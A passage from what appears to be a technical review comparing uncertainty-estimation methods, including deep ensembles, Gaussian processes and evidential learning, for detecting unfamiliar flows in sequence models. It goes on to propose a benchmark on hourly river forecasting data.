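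The table compares six-member ensembles with two other methods by their AUROC for telling unfamiliar flows from familiar ones. A Gaussian process measures how far a code lies from the training codes. Evidential learning trains one network to output a distribution over possible means and variances, so a single pass gives both kinds of uncertainty.

| Method | Distant region, autoencoder only | Distant region, with RNN | Different type of flow, with RNN | Random noise, with RNN |
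|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 6 | 0.952 | 0.541 | 0.574 | 0.720 |
| Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential learning | 0.615 | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.999 |

The ensemble did well until Ebert and colleagues added the RNNs. They think this is probably because they had trained all the RNNs on codes from a single autoencoder, then combined them with different autoencoders. Two autoencoders can use entirely different codes for the same flow, so most of the RNNs received codes they hadn't been trained to process. The members' predictions would then differ on familiar flows as well. Training each RNN with its own autoencoder would be a fairer test.

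The Gaussian process also had an advantage because Ebert and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well those settings separated the unfamiliar test data, which nobody has before a model goes into use. Monte Carlo dropout did poorly on the autoencoder alone, but its dropout rate was 0.001, which switches off only one unit in a thousand on average. The study does show that training a shared component only once to save computation can ruin an ensemble.

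### A comparison on long sequences

Nobody seems to have compared all these methods with a properly trained deep ensemble on long sequences. GRUBE's windows had 12 steps, and the conformal study included no deep ensemble. *Rank-1 Factors* compares BatchEnsemble, Bayesian LSTMs and deep ensembles on hospital records, but the models predict only whether the patient dies, not a value at every step.

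The hourly river data that Gauch and colleagues used would suit such a test. Their faster design trains in about six hours, so five ordinary members would take about 30 hours. A BatchEnsemble, a snapshot ensemble, an LSTM with recurrent dropout and a Bayesian LSTM would add roughly 27 hours, assuming BatchEnsemble takes 1.5 times as long as one network and each of the others takes about as long as one. Repeating everything with five sets of random seeds would take about 12 days on one GPU, not counting tuning. Every member would output a variance, and conformal intervals could reuse the trained networks.

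Testing influence functions would take about ten more training runs, each leaving out one block of the record, to compare the predicted changes with the actual ones. Each run should use the same starting parameters and data order as the original network to reduce the effect of random starts.

The comparison should report the NLL and the coverage at each forecast step, before and after rescaling on held-out data. It should also check whether each method's uncertainty rises in river basins and extreme years absent from the training data. Varying the length of the record from one year to several decades would show whether BatchEnsemble's members become more alike with more data. The comparison should also include a single network with the same total training time as the ensemble, since the time saved by a method that needs only one run could be used to train a larger model.
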